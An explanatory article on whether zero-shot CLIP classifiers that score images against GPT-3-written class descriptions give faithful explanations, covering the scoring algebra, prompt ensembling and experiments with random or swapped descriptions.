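# Interpretability of Zero-Shot Image Classifiers That Use Written Class Descriptions

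## How image classifiers use written class descriptions

A zero-shot image classifier sorts pictures into classes without labelled training pictures of those classes. It relies instead on text about each class, which may be just the class name. In one version, the text is a few short phrases about how members of the class look, such as "a red comb" for a hen. The program measures how well the picture matches each phrase, averages the scores within each class and picks the class with the highest average. It then shows the user the matching phrases as the reasons for the choice.

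Such a phrase is a *description* (many papers write "descriptor"). The visual property it names is a *concept*, and the number the model gives for how well the picture matches the description is a *concept score*. Whether the displayed phrases are the real reasons for a prediction depends on how the model computes these scores.

### CLIP and the class name

A vision-language model (VLM) turns images and texts into vectors in one shared space, so that a program can measure how similar an image and a text are. Most of this research uses OpenAI's VLM, CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. Training uses batches of 32,768 pairs and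 adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of each true pair point in nearly the same direction, while the vectors of mismatched images and texts point in different directions. The similarity measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

This procedure places photographs of hens near the word "hen" using whatever features of the picture and text make the pairing predictable, and these need not include combs or feathers.

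To classify a picture, the user writes one text per class, usually "a photo of a {class}", and the text encoder turns each into a vector. The image encoder does the same for the picture. The probability of class $c$ for image $x$ is then

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(v(x), t(c))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(\cos(v(x), t(c'))/\tau\right)}$$

where $v(x)$ is the image vector, $t(c)$ is the text vector of the class, and the sum runs over all the candidate classes. The temperature $\tau$ is a number that CLIP learns in training, and it controls how much small differences in similarity count. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. At that value a lead of 0.01 in cosine similarity makes one class about 2.7 times as probable as another. The recipe has not changed much: *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*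 (2026) gives the same formula and the same kind of prompt as its starting point.

The wording of the text affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare class name. They gained another 3.5 by averaging the vectors of 80 hand-written templates, such as "a photo of a big {label}". Their best model reached 76.2% accuracy, the same as the original ResNet-50, a network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. Newer models of the same type do better. *Perception Encoder* (2025), a paper on a model from Meta, reports 83.7% for a version still in development.

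Templates are limited because they contain no information about any particular class. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one a bird and the other a machine, and the word alone cannot distinguish them. When CLIP labels a picture "hen", the only explanation available is one similarity score for one short text.

### Attributes written by people

The idea of recognising a class from a list of its properties is older than CLIP. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) learned attributes such as colour and shape from pictures of some animal classes in order to recognise others for which they had no training pictures. A stripe detector trained on tigers can, in principle, help to find a zebra if somebody has written down that zebras have stripes.

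The attribute table came from earlier work in psychology, in which Osherson and colleagues recorded how strongly people associate 85 attributes with 50 kinds of animal. The accompanying data, *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), pairs that table with 30,475 images. People's judgments therefore linked classes to attributes, and labelled images linked attributes to pixels.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) turned this two-stage design into a general method for neural networks. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from the image and then computes the class from those predictions alone. The full model is $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the image $x$ to a list of concept values and $f$ maps that list to a class. Unlike a zero-shot classifier, it learns from labelled examples of every class it has to recognise.

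The bottleneck makes it easier than in an ordinary network to intervene on individual concepts and to measure concept accuracy separately from task accuracy. For example, a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays might predict a bone spur that the radiologist can tell is an artefact of the image. The radiologist can correct that one value, and $f$ recomputes the grade. *Concept accuracy* is how often $g$ gets the concepts right, and *task accuracy* is how often the final answer is right. Koh and colleagues write that when concept accuracy is low, there is no reason to expect interventions to give meaningful results.

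On CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck model got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for a comparable network without concepts. The bottleneck model's average error on the concepts was about 3%. However, the annotations for the 112 bird attributes were noisy, so the researchers settled them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow black-winged, whatever its own photograph showed. A network can therefore achieve a low concept error by recognising the species and inferring the attributes from it.

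Annotation is also expensive, so researchers turned to language models for concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a "label-free" variant from 2023, in which a language model proposes the concepts, CLIP's similarities replace human labels, and only the final layer learns from labelled classes. The earlier zero-shot method did without that layer as well.

### Descriptions written by GPT-3

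In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) built a classifier without an attribute table, annotators or training. They call the approach "classification by description".

The method begins by asking GPT-3, a text-only language model from OpenAI, "What are useful features for distinguishing a {category name} in a photo?" The prompt also includes the opening words of the answer and a trailing hyphen, which is usually enough to make GPT-3 continue with a bulleted list. Adding one or two sample answers makes the format more reliable. The sample for a lemur includes "long tail", "large eyes" and "clawed hands and feet". Each bullet becomes one description, and the bullets together form the set $D(c)$ for class $c$.

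Next, a template puts the class name in front of each description, giving texts like "hen, which has a red comb". Menon and Vondrick include the name because descriptions are often relative to the class. For example, a long tail on a mouse is shorter than a short tail on an elephant. CLIP's text encoder then turns the full text into a vector.

The score of a class is the plain average of its concept scores:

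$$s(c,x) = \frac{\phi(d_1,x) + \phi(d_2,x) + \dots + \phi(d_n,x)}{n}$$

Here $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the $n$ descriptions in $D(c)$, and $\phi(d_i,x)$ is the concept score of description $d_i$ for image $x$. The classifier predicts the class with the highest $s(c,x)$. Because the scores are averaged, classes can have different numbers of descriptions, and the classifier can still predict "hen" when the hen's feet are out of the frame. Menon and Vondrick define $\phi$ as the log probability that the description applies to the image, but they compute CLIP similarity instead, which has no fixed threshold above which a concept counts as present.

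The explanation is a bar chart in which the length of each bar shows the score of one description. The project page for *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2023) includes an example for the class "breakfast burrito". Its seven bars span only 1.5 points, from "cheese" at 30.7 to "eggs" at 32.2, with tortilla, vegetables, salsa, hot sauce and meat in between. The class score, 31.4, is the average of all the bars. The numbers appear to be cosine similarities times 100. The labels leave out the class name that the template adds, so a reader sees only "eggs", although the published method compares the picture with a text about a breakfast burrito which has eggs.

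The same chart can show why the classifier rejected another class. In one of Menon and Vondrick's examples, CLIP labels an airliner an albatross when it works from class names. The description-based classifier labels the image correctly, and bars next to the prediction show how poorly the albatross descriptions fit. Menon and Vondrick also used the method to find things that became known only after CLIP's training, and they edited the descriptions of "wedding" to cover more cultures.

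They report accuracy gains in nearly every case, though the size of the gain varies a good deal. With ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, accuracy rose from 58.46% to 62.97% on ImageNet but only from 51.95% to 52.57% on the CUB birds. They suspect that GPT-3 does not produce the specialised descriptions needed to tell bird species apart.

The baseline is CLIP prompted with only the class name. They explain in a footnote that they left out the 80 hand-written templates because those take a lot of manual work for each dataset. Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022) did test the templates in *What does a platypus look like?*, and their results affect how to interpret the gain.

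| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Bare class name | Menon and Vondrick | 80 hand-written templates | CuPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 58.46 | 62.97 | 63.36 | 64.38 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 64.05 | 68.03 | 68.31 | 69.62 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.58 | 75.00 | 75.54 | 76.69 |

At all three sizes, the descriptions do slightly worse than templates that contain no information about how any class looks. The rise from 58.46 to 62.97 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that CLIP uses the described features. Sentences like "a photo of a big {label}" give about the same improvement, even though being big is not a plausible reason for the prediction.

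CuPL, in the last column, is the method of Pratt and colleagues. It also gets its text from GPT-3, but in whole sentences, such as "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes." For ImageNet, they asked GPT-3 five questions about each class and took ten answers to each. They then averaged the 50 text vectors into one class vector and compared the image with it. CuPL beats the templates by about one point on ImageNet, but it has no bar chart because the sentences are averaged before they are compared with the image. Pratt and colleagues think Menon and Vondrick's method probably loses accuracy because of the strict list format that its explanations require.

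Both methods are still in use. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) uses them as baselines, and *Beyond Templates* (2026) has open language models write class descriptions for satellite images.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Menon and Vondrick argue for their model on interpretability as well as accuracy. They call it "explainable by construction" because it has to compute the concept scores before it can compute a class, so anyone who reads the scores can see the basis of the decision. They contrast this with heatmaps and other explanations that a second procedure produces afterward, which may have little to do with the decision. In their system, they write, we can know that the model labeled a picture "tiger" because it detected stripes and not a tail.

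This is a claim to faithfulness, in the sense that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe for language-processing models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A *faithful* explanation names what produced the prediction. A *plausible* explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They give the example of a judge who reads a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-sounding reason, and mistakenly believes that the forecast was based on that reason.

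People cannot test whether explanations are faithful by rating them, because anyone who could tell which explanation was right would already understand the model. Better decisions by users do not show that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

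Phrases such as "a red comb" are highly plausible explanations, because GPT-3 learned to write them from text by people describing what they saw. This makes them easy to accept too quickly. For models described as interpretable by design, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating interpretability as a claim that still needs evidence and testing it like any other explanation. They also recommend judging faithfulness by degree, since a perfectly faithful explanation probably does not exist.

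### What a bar in the chart asserts

A reader who sees a bar labeled "red comb" next to the prediction "hen" may conclude several things. Some of these conclusions can be true while others are false, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

We can check whether a description is true of its class without referring to the classifier. For a description of hens, a poultry book is enough. Lampert and colleagues' system used a table of human judgements about which descriptions fit each class. GPT-3's descriptions don't have that safeguard. When asked about the ImageNet class "Vespa", a make of scooter, GPT-3 described a wasp. A false description is a defect, but it does not make the explanation unfaithful. If a classifier really did look for wings on scooters, a chart with a bar for wings would accurately explain its decision, even though the decision was a bad one.

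A concept score may not detect the concept it is named for. The bar for "red comb" should be long when a red comb is visible and short when it is not. Even concept bottleneck models, which learn from labelled concepts, can fail this test. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept predictions back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. These models predict the class from the concept scores alone, so a score can decide the prediction without detecting the feature in its label. CLIP's concept scores have had less supervision, because CLIP was not trained on images labelled for concepts such as combs. Menon and Vondrick show the highest-scoring images for several descriptions, which gives some idea of how well the scores work but is a much looser check than the concept accuracy that Koh and colleagues report.

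A concept can be visible in an image and scored correctly even though the prediction depends on something else. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) shows this for ordinary classifiers trained only on images and class labels. Earlier methods explain such a classifier by finding the phrases that CLIP rates as most similar to the image. For a photograph of a brambling, a small finch, they return phrases like "birdseed" and "feeding on ground". The photograph does show seeds, but many birds eat seeds, so "birdseed" does not explain why the classifier chose brambling over other birds.

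Yamauchi and colleagues measure a phrase's effect on a prediction by slightly shifting the classifier's internal vector for the image to make it more similar to the phrase, then recording whether the predicted class's score rises or falls. For a ResNet-50, the top phrase from one similarity-based method lowered the score in 39% of cases. The rate for their own method was 3.6%, as expected, because it selects phrases by this same measure. The 39% result is more informative because it shows that how well a phrase matches the picture is a poor guide to what moved the prediction.

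In Menon and Vondrick's classifier, by contrast, every concept score goes into the class average. There is also some evidence that the wording of descriptions changes which parts of a picture affect the prediction. Pratt and colleagues computed Shapley values, which use a method from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among regions of the image, once with CuPL's sentences and once with the standard templates. GPT-3's sentences about the Schipperke, a small black dog, mention its tail ten times, and the tail in the photograph mattered much more with those sentences than with the templates. Across a larger set of animals, the body parts that the sentences mentioned most also gained the most importance. But Pratt and colleagues replaced all the text for a class at once, so their result applies to the 50 sentences together. It doesn't show whether any single phrase made the difference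 for a given picture, although most people would take a bar in the chart to mean that the phrase did.

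## What the scoring formula guarantees

Menon and Vondrick call their classifier "explainable by construction". This is a claim about its scoring formula, which takes the plain average of the concept scores. Algebra can settle much of the claim without experiments.

### One vector per class

The program rescales all of CLIP's vectors to length 1 before it compares them. For such vectors the cosine is the same as the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Let $v$ be the image vector and $t_1$ to $t_n$ the text vectors of the descriptions of class $c$. Then

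$$s(c,x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v\cdot t_i = v\cdot\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i\right) = v\cdot m_c$$

where $m_c$ is the mean of the text vectors. The sum can move inside the brackets because the dot product is linear.

The mean $m_c$ does not depend on the image, so a programmer could compute it once for each class, delete the descriptions, and still give every image exactly the same class scores and labels. The classifier would lose only the bar chart. Machine learning researchers call a vector that represents a whole class a *prototype*, and this classifier has one per class. It can classify an image without computing the concept scores.

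Menon and Vondrick contrast averaging the similarities with comparing the image to an average vector, or prototype, as CLIP does with its hand-written templates. They write that averaging similarities "enables interpretability" because the class score then splits into one part per description. But the equation shows that the two procedures differ only in the length of a vector. The usual procedure, described in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), averages the text vectors and then rescales the result to length 1. Menon and Vondrick's formula does not rescale the mean, whose length is less than 1 unless all the text vectors are identical. A class whose descriptions are very unlike each other therefore scores slightly lower on every picture.

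Averaging the scores and comparing the image with the rescaled mean give nearly the same accuracy. In *Descriptor and Word Soups*, Liao, Tsiligkaridis and Kulis (2023) tested both methods with GPT-3's descriptions on CLIP ViT-B/16. On ImageNet, averaging the scores gave 68.6% and using the rescaled mean gave 68.2%. Over ten other datasets, averaging gave 65.4% and the rescaled mean gave 65.6%. So CuPL, which has no bar chart, makes its decisions in almost the same way as the classifier that has one.

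The equivalence depends on the plain average. If each class took the highest of its concept scores instead, no single vector could replace the list, and a user could point to the one description that set the score. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tried taking the maximum with ViT-B/32 on eleven datasets. Mean accuracy fell from 56.05% to 54.74%, just below the 55.01% that CLIP reached with class names alone. They read the drop as a sign that the meaning of the descriptions contributes little. That seems too strong, since under a maximum a single chance match can make a wrong class win.

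### Different bars, same classifier

Since only the mean matters, two lists of descriptions with the same mean make the same classifier, even if their bars look different. In an example with three coordinates, versions A and B of a class each have two descriptions.

| | Text vector | Score for image (0.6, 0, 0.8) | Score for image (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, description 1 | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.64 |
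| A, description 2 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| A, average | (0, 0, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| B, description 1 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| B, description 2 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| B, average | (0, 0, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For the image (0.6, 0, 0.8), the chart for version A shows one perfect match and one poor one, and a reader would conclude that the first description produced the class score. The chart for version B shows two equal bars. The class score is 0.64 in both versions. Their scores also match on every other image, because both pairs of description vectors average to (0, 0, 0.8), so nobody could tell A from B by their predictions.

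There are infinitely many pairs like these. Rotating the two text vectors together around their mean doesn't change the mean, but for this image it can produce any pair of bars from 0.64 and 0.64 to 1.00 and 0.28. CLIP's vectors have hundreds of coordinates, so they can rotate in many more directions. Models that train weights for the concepts allow even more freedom, since enough random concepts can reproduce any linear classifier.

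A classifier that computed 0.64 for both descriptions would have made the same decision on this image and all others, so neither the decision nor high accuracy is evidence that the perfect match was what mattered. This is true even though the program did compute 1.00 and 0.28, and the bars are fixed for the particular list the user supplied. A real list may also have no exact equivalent, because English phrases do not reach every possible vector.

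### A class name in every prompt

Every prompt for the class "hen" contains the word "hen", but the chart leaves it out. Averaging keeps what the prompts share and partly cancels their differences.

Suppose that each text vector is roughly the sum of a part for the name and a part for the description. Each concept score is then a fixed amount for the name plus a correction for the description. Here is how that could work out for one photograph, with invented numbers:

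| | Name part | Corrections | Bars | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | 0.30 | 0.01, −0.01, 0.00 | 0.31, 0.29, 0.30 | 0.300 |
| Albatross | 0.24 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.25, 0.27 | 0.260 |

Hen wins by 0.040, and its shortest bar is longer than the longest bar for albatross. With CLIP's multiplier of 100, that lead would make hen about 55 times as probable. Yet the descriptions favour albatross, because its corrections average 0.020 and those for hen average zero. The name alone puts hen 0.060 ahead, and the descriptions reduce that lead by a third, to 0.040. If someone swapped the two lists of descriptions, so that CLIP received texts like "hen, which has long, narrow wings", hen's score would rise to 0.320 and albatross's would fall to 0.240.

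Measurements suggest that the example, if anything, overstates the effect of the descriptions. In *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees*, Xue, Han and colleagues (2025) changed one part of the prompt at a time on six datasets. Replacing the right label with a wrong one lowered the similarity by 5.91 on average. Replacing a fitting description with an unfitting one, such as "a bird with blue wheels", lowered it by 0.23. These figures appear to be cosines times 100, which makes them 0.059 and 0.0023. On a dataset of flowers, the unfitting descriptions scored slightly higher than the fitting ones. However, the label figure is an average over all kinds of wrong labels. The names of two similar finches may score almost the same for a picture of either, and then a small difference from the descriptions could decide which is chosen. The effect of removing the names on accuracy has to be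 tested by experiment, and the drop can be large. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) reported a drop from 59.5% to 15.5% on ImageNet.

The additive split is an approximation. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is exact only when going from "blue bike" to "red bike" changes the vector in the same way as going from "blue house" to "red house". CLIP's vectors only approximately meet this condition. "Green house" is one exception, because "house" affects what "green" means.

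Trager and colleagues tested the approximation on MIT-States, a set of pictures labelled with adjective-noun pairs. Replacing the vectors of 28,175 pairs with 360 vectors for the separate adjectives and nouns raised accuracy on the pairs from 7.7% to 11.5%. On a dataset of shoes, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. Adjective-noun captions are simpler than full descriptions such as "hen, which has a red comb", so the approximation may be worse for those descriptions.

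The bars also do not determine how each score splits between the name part and the corrections. If we subtract 0.02 from the name part of hen and add 0.02 to each of its three corrections, every bar stays the same, but the corrections for hen now average 0.020, the same as those for albatross. So a reader who has only the six bars cannot tell whether the names or the descriptions determined the result.

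Trager and colleagues make the split unique by requiring the name parts and the description parts each to sum to zero. Finding this split takes prompts that pair every name with every description, including "albatross, which has a red comb", which the ordinary classifier never scores. Each part then measures a name or a description relative to the others in the set.

### Why this class and not another

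The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so only differences between the classes' scores affect the outcome. If we add 0.05 to every bar of every class, all the evidence looks stronger, but no prediction changes.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, studied this problem in models that score each class by adding up one term per feature. They proved that adding the same amount to a feature's term in every class leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. To show how misleading this can be, they plotted six toy three-class models that make identical predictions, although all three curves rise in one model, all three fall in another, and the curves in a third oscillate. A class's probability can also fall while its score rises, because the scores of other classes are rising faster.

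An explanation therefore has to name the rival. For classifiers with a linear last step, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, show that the choice between two classes depends only on the difference between their class vectors. Here that means

$$s(\text{hen},x) - s(\text{albatross},x) = v\cdot(m_{\text{hen}} - m_{\text{albatross}})$$

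Any part of the image vector at right angles to this difference supports both classes equally. If feathers raise the scores for hen and albatross by the same amount, they are no reason to prefer hen to albatross, however long the "feathers" bar is. They could still be a good reason to prefer hen to airliner. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a biography that a program has labelled "dentist". The mention of a medical centre helps to rule out an accountant but does little to rule out a surgeon.

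People already expect explanations of this sort. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, people explain why one event happened rather than another, even when they do not state the alternative.

Menon and Vondrick partly address this by printing the bars of a rejected class next to those of the predicted one. But the two lists of descriptions do not match item for item. "Red comb", for example, has no counterpart among the albatross descriptions. In the invented example, every comparison of bars favours hen, even though the descriptions favour albatross.

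One comparison is possible from the chart alone. Deleting description $i$ from a list of $n$ changes the class score by

$$\frac{s(c,x) - \phi(d_i,x)}{n-1}$$

A description thus raises the score of its class only if its bar is longer than the average bar for that class. In the "breakfast burrito" chart, "cheese" scores 30.7, below the average of 31.4 for the seven bars. Deleting it would raise the burrito score, and the lead over every other class, by about 0.12, even though the "cheese" bar is 95% as long as the longest one and looks like a reason for the label.

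### No score that means "present"

The cheese bar also does not show whether CLIP detected any cheese. A reader would need to know which scores count as a detection, and CLIP's training does not set such a threshold. The training loss depends only on how true pairs score relative to mismatched ones, so adding 0.1 to every similarity in a batch would not change it. Zero has no special status either, because, as Trager and colleagues point out, the origin of the text space does not correspond to an empty text.

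*CLIPScore* (2021), a paper on a method for rating image captions, reports no negative cosines between images and captions in four collections of captions. If zero meant "absent", every caption would have fitted its image to some degree. The researchers rescaled the scores for convenience and warned that their constants apply only to CLIP ViT-B/32. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), by contrast, reports an average cosine near zero between images and captions from MSCOCO, a dataset of captioned photographs.

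On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, Liao and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.301 between an image and its correct label, and 0.173 between an image and a wrong one. The cosine for correct labels varied with the subject, from about 0.27 for textures to 0.32 for pets. A cutoff of 0.30 would therefore accept a typical correct label for a pet but reject a typical correct label for a texture.

They also found that similarity scores can rise while accuracy falls. When they added the nonsense phrase "soviet vbulletin inexpensive" to every class name, the average similarity to the correct label rose from 0.301 to 0.320. The similarity to wrong labels rose more, from 0.173 to 0.195, and accuracy fell by 5.1 percentage points.

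Similarity scores can be given a fixed meaning by calibrating them afterwards. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) did this for six models that compare sentences with each other, each of which produces cosines in its own narrow range. He fitted a rising curve from the cosines to human ratings, after which one threshold worked for all six models. The scale still depended on the ratings, and its values shifted on datasets that people had rated differently. Doing the same for concept scores would require images that people have labelled for concepts such as combs and cheese, and avoiding such labels was much of the appeal of the zero-shot method.

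When CLIP mistook an airliner for an albatross, Menon and Vondrick's model chose airliner over albatross only because the airliner descriptions had a higher average score. They write that their model disregards the albatross "because it cannot identify features similar to a bird", but their formula has no step that decides whether a feature is present.

### What does follow from the formula

The class score is the average of the bars, so nothing else contributes to it. If the designer printed the full prompts, including the class names, and the bars for every competing class, a reader could check the prediction with a calculator. The reader still couldn't tell why CLIP gave "hen, which has a red comb" a score of 0.31, because that number comes out of two large neural networks.

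Editing the text also changes the classifier directly, without retraining. Replacing one of $n$ descriptions changes the class score for each picture by the difference between the new and the old concept score, divided by $n$. An edit has no effect on predictions only if it leaves the mean vector unchanged, as in the switch from version A to version B, and edits to real phrases will hardly ever do that. Designers can also change the scoring rule. For the class "wedding", Menon and Vondrick wrote five lists, one for each of five wedding traditions, and accepted the class if any of the five had the highest average, so "wedding" had five prototypes instead of one.

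However, an edit may not change the scores in the direction its words suggest. Adding "soviet vbulletin inexpensive" also changed the classifier. If a user replaces "red comb" with "blue comb", the scores for hen will change, but it takes an experiment to find out whether they rise for birds with blue combs.

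## Experiments that swap in random or wrong descriptions

If a classifier relies on what its descriptions mean, replacing them with nonsense should make it less accurate. Roth and colleagues tested this on Menon and Vondrick's classifier. They kept the class names, the scoring formula and CLIP the same, and changed only the words that follow "which has".

They first took a random sample of the descriptions GPT-3 had written for a dataset, as many as a class has on average, and gave that same set to every class. A hen and an airliner might both be described as something "which has sharp claws". The meaning of the descriptions cannot favour any class, because every class shares them. Yet with CLIP ViT-B/32, mean accuracy over eight datasets was 58.16%, compared with 58.56% when each class had its own descriptions and 57.34% with class names alone. Doubling the size of the shared set raised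 accuracy to 58.29%.

### WaffleCLIP

Roth and colleagues then dropped real descriptions. Their method, WaffleCLIP, follows the class name with random words ("foot loud") or random characters ("jmhj, !J#m"), giving CLIP texts like "A photo of a hen, which has foot loud." The number of words and the length of each word match the averages for the class names in the dataset, so there is nothing to tune. Each class gets 30 strings, half made of words and half of characters, and the researchers repeated the experiment with seven random seeds. The eight datasets cover everyday objects (ImageNet and a newer test set for it), birds, pets, food, textures, places and satellite images.

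| Mean accuracy over eight datasets (%) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 57.34 | 67.34 | 52.51 |
| GPT-3 descriptions | 58.56 | 69.14 | 54.77 |
| WaffleCLIP (words and characters) | 58.57 | 68.95 | 54.20 |
| Random words only | 58.18 | 68.73 | 55.24 |
| Random characters only | 58.59 | 68.02 | 53.79 |

GPT-3's descriptions and WaffleCLIP are tied on ViT-B/32, since WaffleCLIP's average varied by about 0.4 points between seeds. GPT-3's descriptions did slightly better on the other two models, although random words alone beat them on ResNet50.

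Descriptions also improve accuracy less than Menon and Vondrick's comparison with bare class names suggested. When Roth and colleagues put "A photo of a" before the class name in every condition, descriptions raised ImageNet accuracy by only 1.1 points, from 62.01% to 63.12%. Using random strings instead of descriptions raised it to 63.31%.

Textures are an exception. There, GPT-3's descriptions beat the random strings on all three models, most clearly on ViT-L/14, with 56.60% against 53.94%.

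Liao and colleagues got a similar result with ViT-B/16 on ten datasets. Sixteen random strings per class gave 65.58% and sixteen randomly chosen descriptions gave 65.65%, about the same as GPT-3's own lists. On ViT-g/14, the largest model they tried, GPT-3's descriptions did worse than class names alone (77.14% against 77.58%), while random strings did slightly better (77.72%).

High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the bar chart is faithful. WaffleCLIP could also produce a chart, with a bar for the random string "jmhj, !J#m", and its accuracy would support that chart equally well. Enough random concepts can reproduce any linear classifier if their weights are trained, but that effect doesn't explain this result because nobody trained any weights here.

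### Prompt ensembling

Nonsense descriptions can help because of *prompt ensembling*, or averaging over several wordings of the same class name, as Radford and colleagues did with their 80 templates. Ensembling works because it is hard to predict how any single wording will affect accuracy. Liao and colleagues added one phrase at a time to every class name in a dataset of cats and dogs. "Which is a medium-sized, short-haired cat" raised accuracy by 3.0 points, even though many of the classes are dogs, and "which is a boat with sails" lowered it by 6.9.

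The additive split from the previous section shows what averaging does. Write the text vector for class $c$ with added words $i$ as

$$t_{c,i} = n_c + w_i + r_{c,i}$$

where $n_c$ is the part for the name, $w_i$ the part for the added words, and $r_{c,i}$ a remainder peculiar to that combination. If every class gets the same $k$ strings, its mean vector is

$$m_c = n_c + \bar{w} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{c,i}$$

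The term $\bar{w}$, the average of the added parts, shifts every class score for a picture by the same amount, so it changes no prediction. That leaves the name plus an average of the remainders. If the remainders were independent and equally variable, averaging $k$ of them would divide the variance by $k$. So 30 nonsense strings give a less noisy estimate of where CLIP places the name "hen" than one sentence does. Real remainders are not independent, and the benefit levels off. Roth and colleagues found that four pairs of random strings were enough to compete with GPT-3's descriptions, and that going from 15 pairs to 30 made little difference.

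They also tried adding random noise directly to the class vector, with 30 noisy copies per class. Small amounts of noise gave the same accuracy as plain CLIP, and large amounts reduced it. This fits the ensembling account, because noisy copies of one vector average to roughly that vector, including its original remainder. A new wording, by contrast, produces a new remainder because the name goes through the text encoder again.

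WaffleCLIP's random strings even did better than purpose-written prompt templates. Mean accuracy over eleven datasets was 56.31% for WaffleCLIP, 55.58% for 30 templates drawn at random from Radford and colleagues' set, and 55.01% for a single prompt.

Differences between wordings may sometimes carry information, although the ensembling account treats them as noise. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) disputes that assumption for object detection, where a program has to find the part of a picture that matches a text. Scores for many regions varied because the regions matched some prompts closely and others poorly, and averaging favoured bland regions that matched every prompt moderately well. A list of descriptions could lose information in the same way if a close match for "red comb" is averaged with weaker matches for the other descriptions.

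### The best match instead of the average

Scoring each class by its best-matching description avoids that dilution and also removes the ensembling. Roth and colleagues found that, with GPT-3's lists, this method lowered mean accuracy to just below that of plain CLIP. Satellite images and places account for about two thirds of the drop, while accuracy on pets rose from 86.54% to 88.03%.

In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) tested taking the maximum over better-chosen descriptions. CLIP first selects the three most likely classes for a picture. For each class, the method then searches all the descriptions GPT-3 wrote for the dataset and picks the five that best separate labelled photographs of that class from photographs of the other two. With these descriptions, taking the maximum beat averaging over GPT-3's own lists on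 five of seven datasets. Accuracy rose from 52.47% to 55.62% on birds and from 43.29% to 53.10% on satellite images, but fell by more than a percentage point on both versions of ImageNet.

The earlier drop is therefore due more to GPT-3's lists than to CLIP, which can use a single well-chosen phrase. However, choosing that phrase required labelled pictures of every class, so the method is no longer zero-shot. The chosen phrases may also be false. For the texture "crosshatched", the method picked "stretchy and flexible" and "often surrounded by loose debris". These phrases helped CLIP tell textures apart, but they would mislead a user who read them as reasons.

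### Lists from the wrong class

Unlike nonsense, which carries no information about any class, a list written for another class is misleading. Roth and colleagues tested several replacements of this sort on ViT-B/32, using the same eight datasets.

| Text added to the class name | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The class's own GPT-3 list | 58.56 |
| One random set shared by all classes | 58.16 |
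| The class's own list with its words shuffled | 57.55 |
| Nothing | 57.34 |
| A different random set for each class | 56.82 |
| The whole list of another class | 55.03 |

They present these results as further evidence that averaging produces the gain, and the recovery in accuracy to 58.02% when each class got five times as many random descriptions supports this. But the table also contains the best evidence that the content of the lists matters. GPT-3's lists beat random lists of the same size by 1.7 points and swapped lists by 3.5. These comparisons are fairer to GPT-3's lists than the one with WaffleCLIP, because the random and swapped lists also differ between classes. When lists differ, the added words no longer cancel, and they can push a picture towards the wrong class. WaffleCLIP avoids this risk because it uses the same strings for every class.

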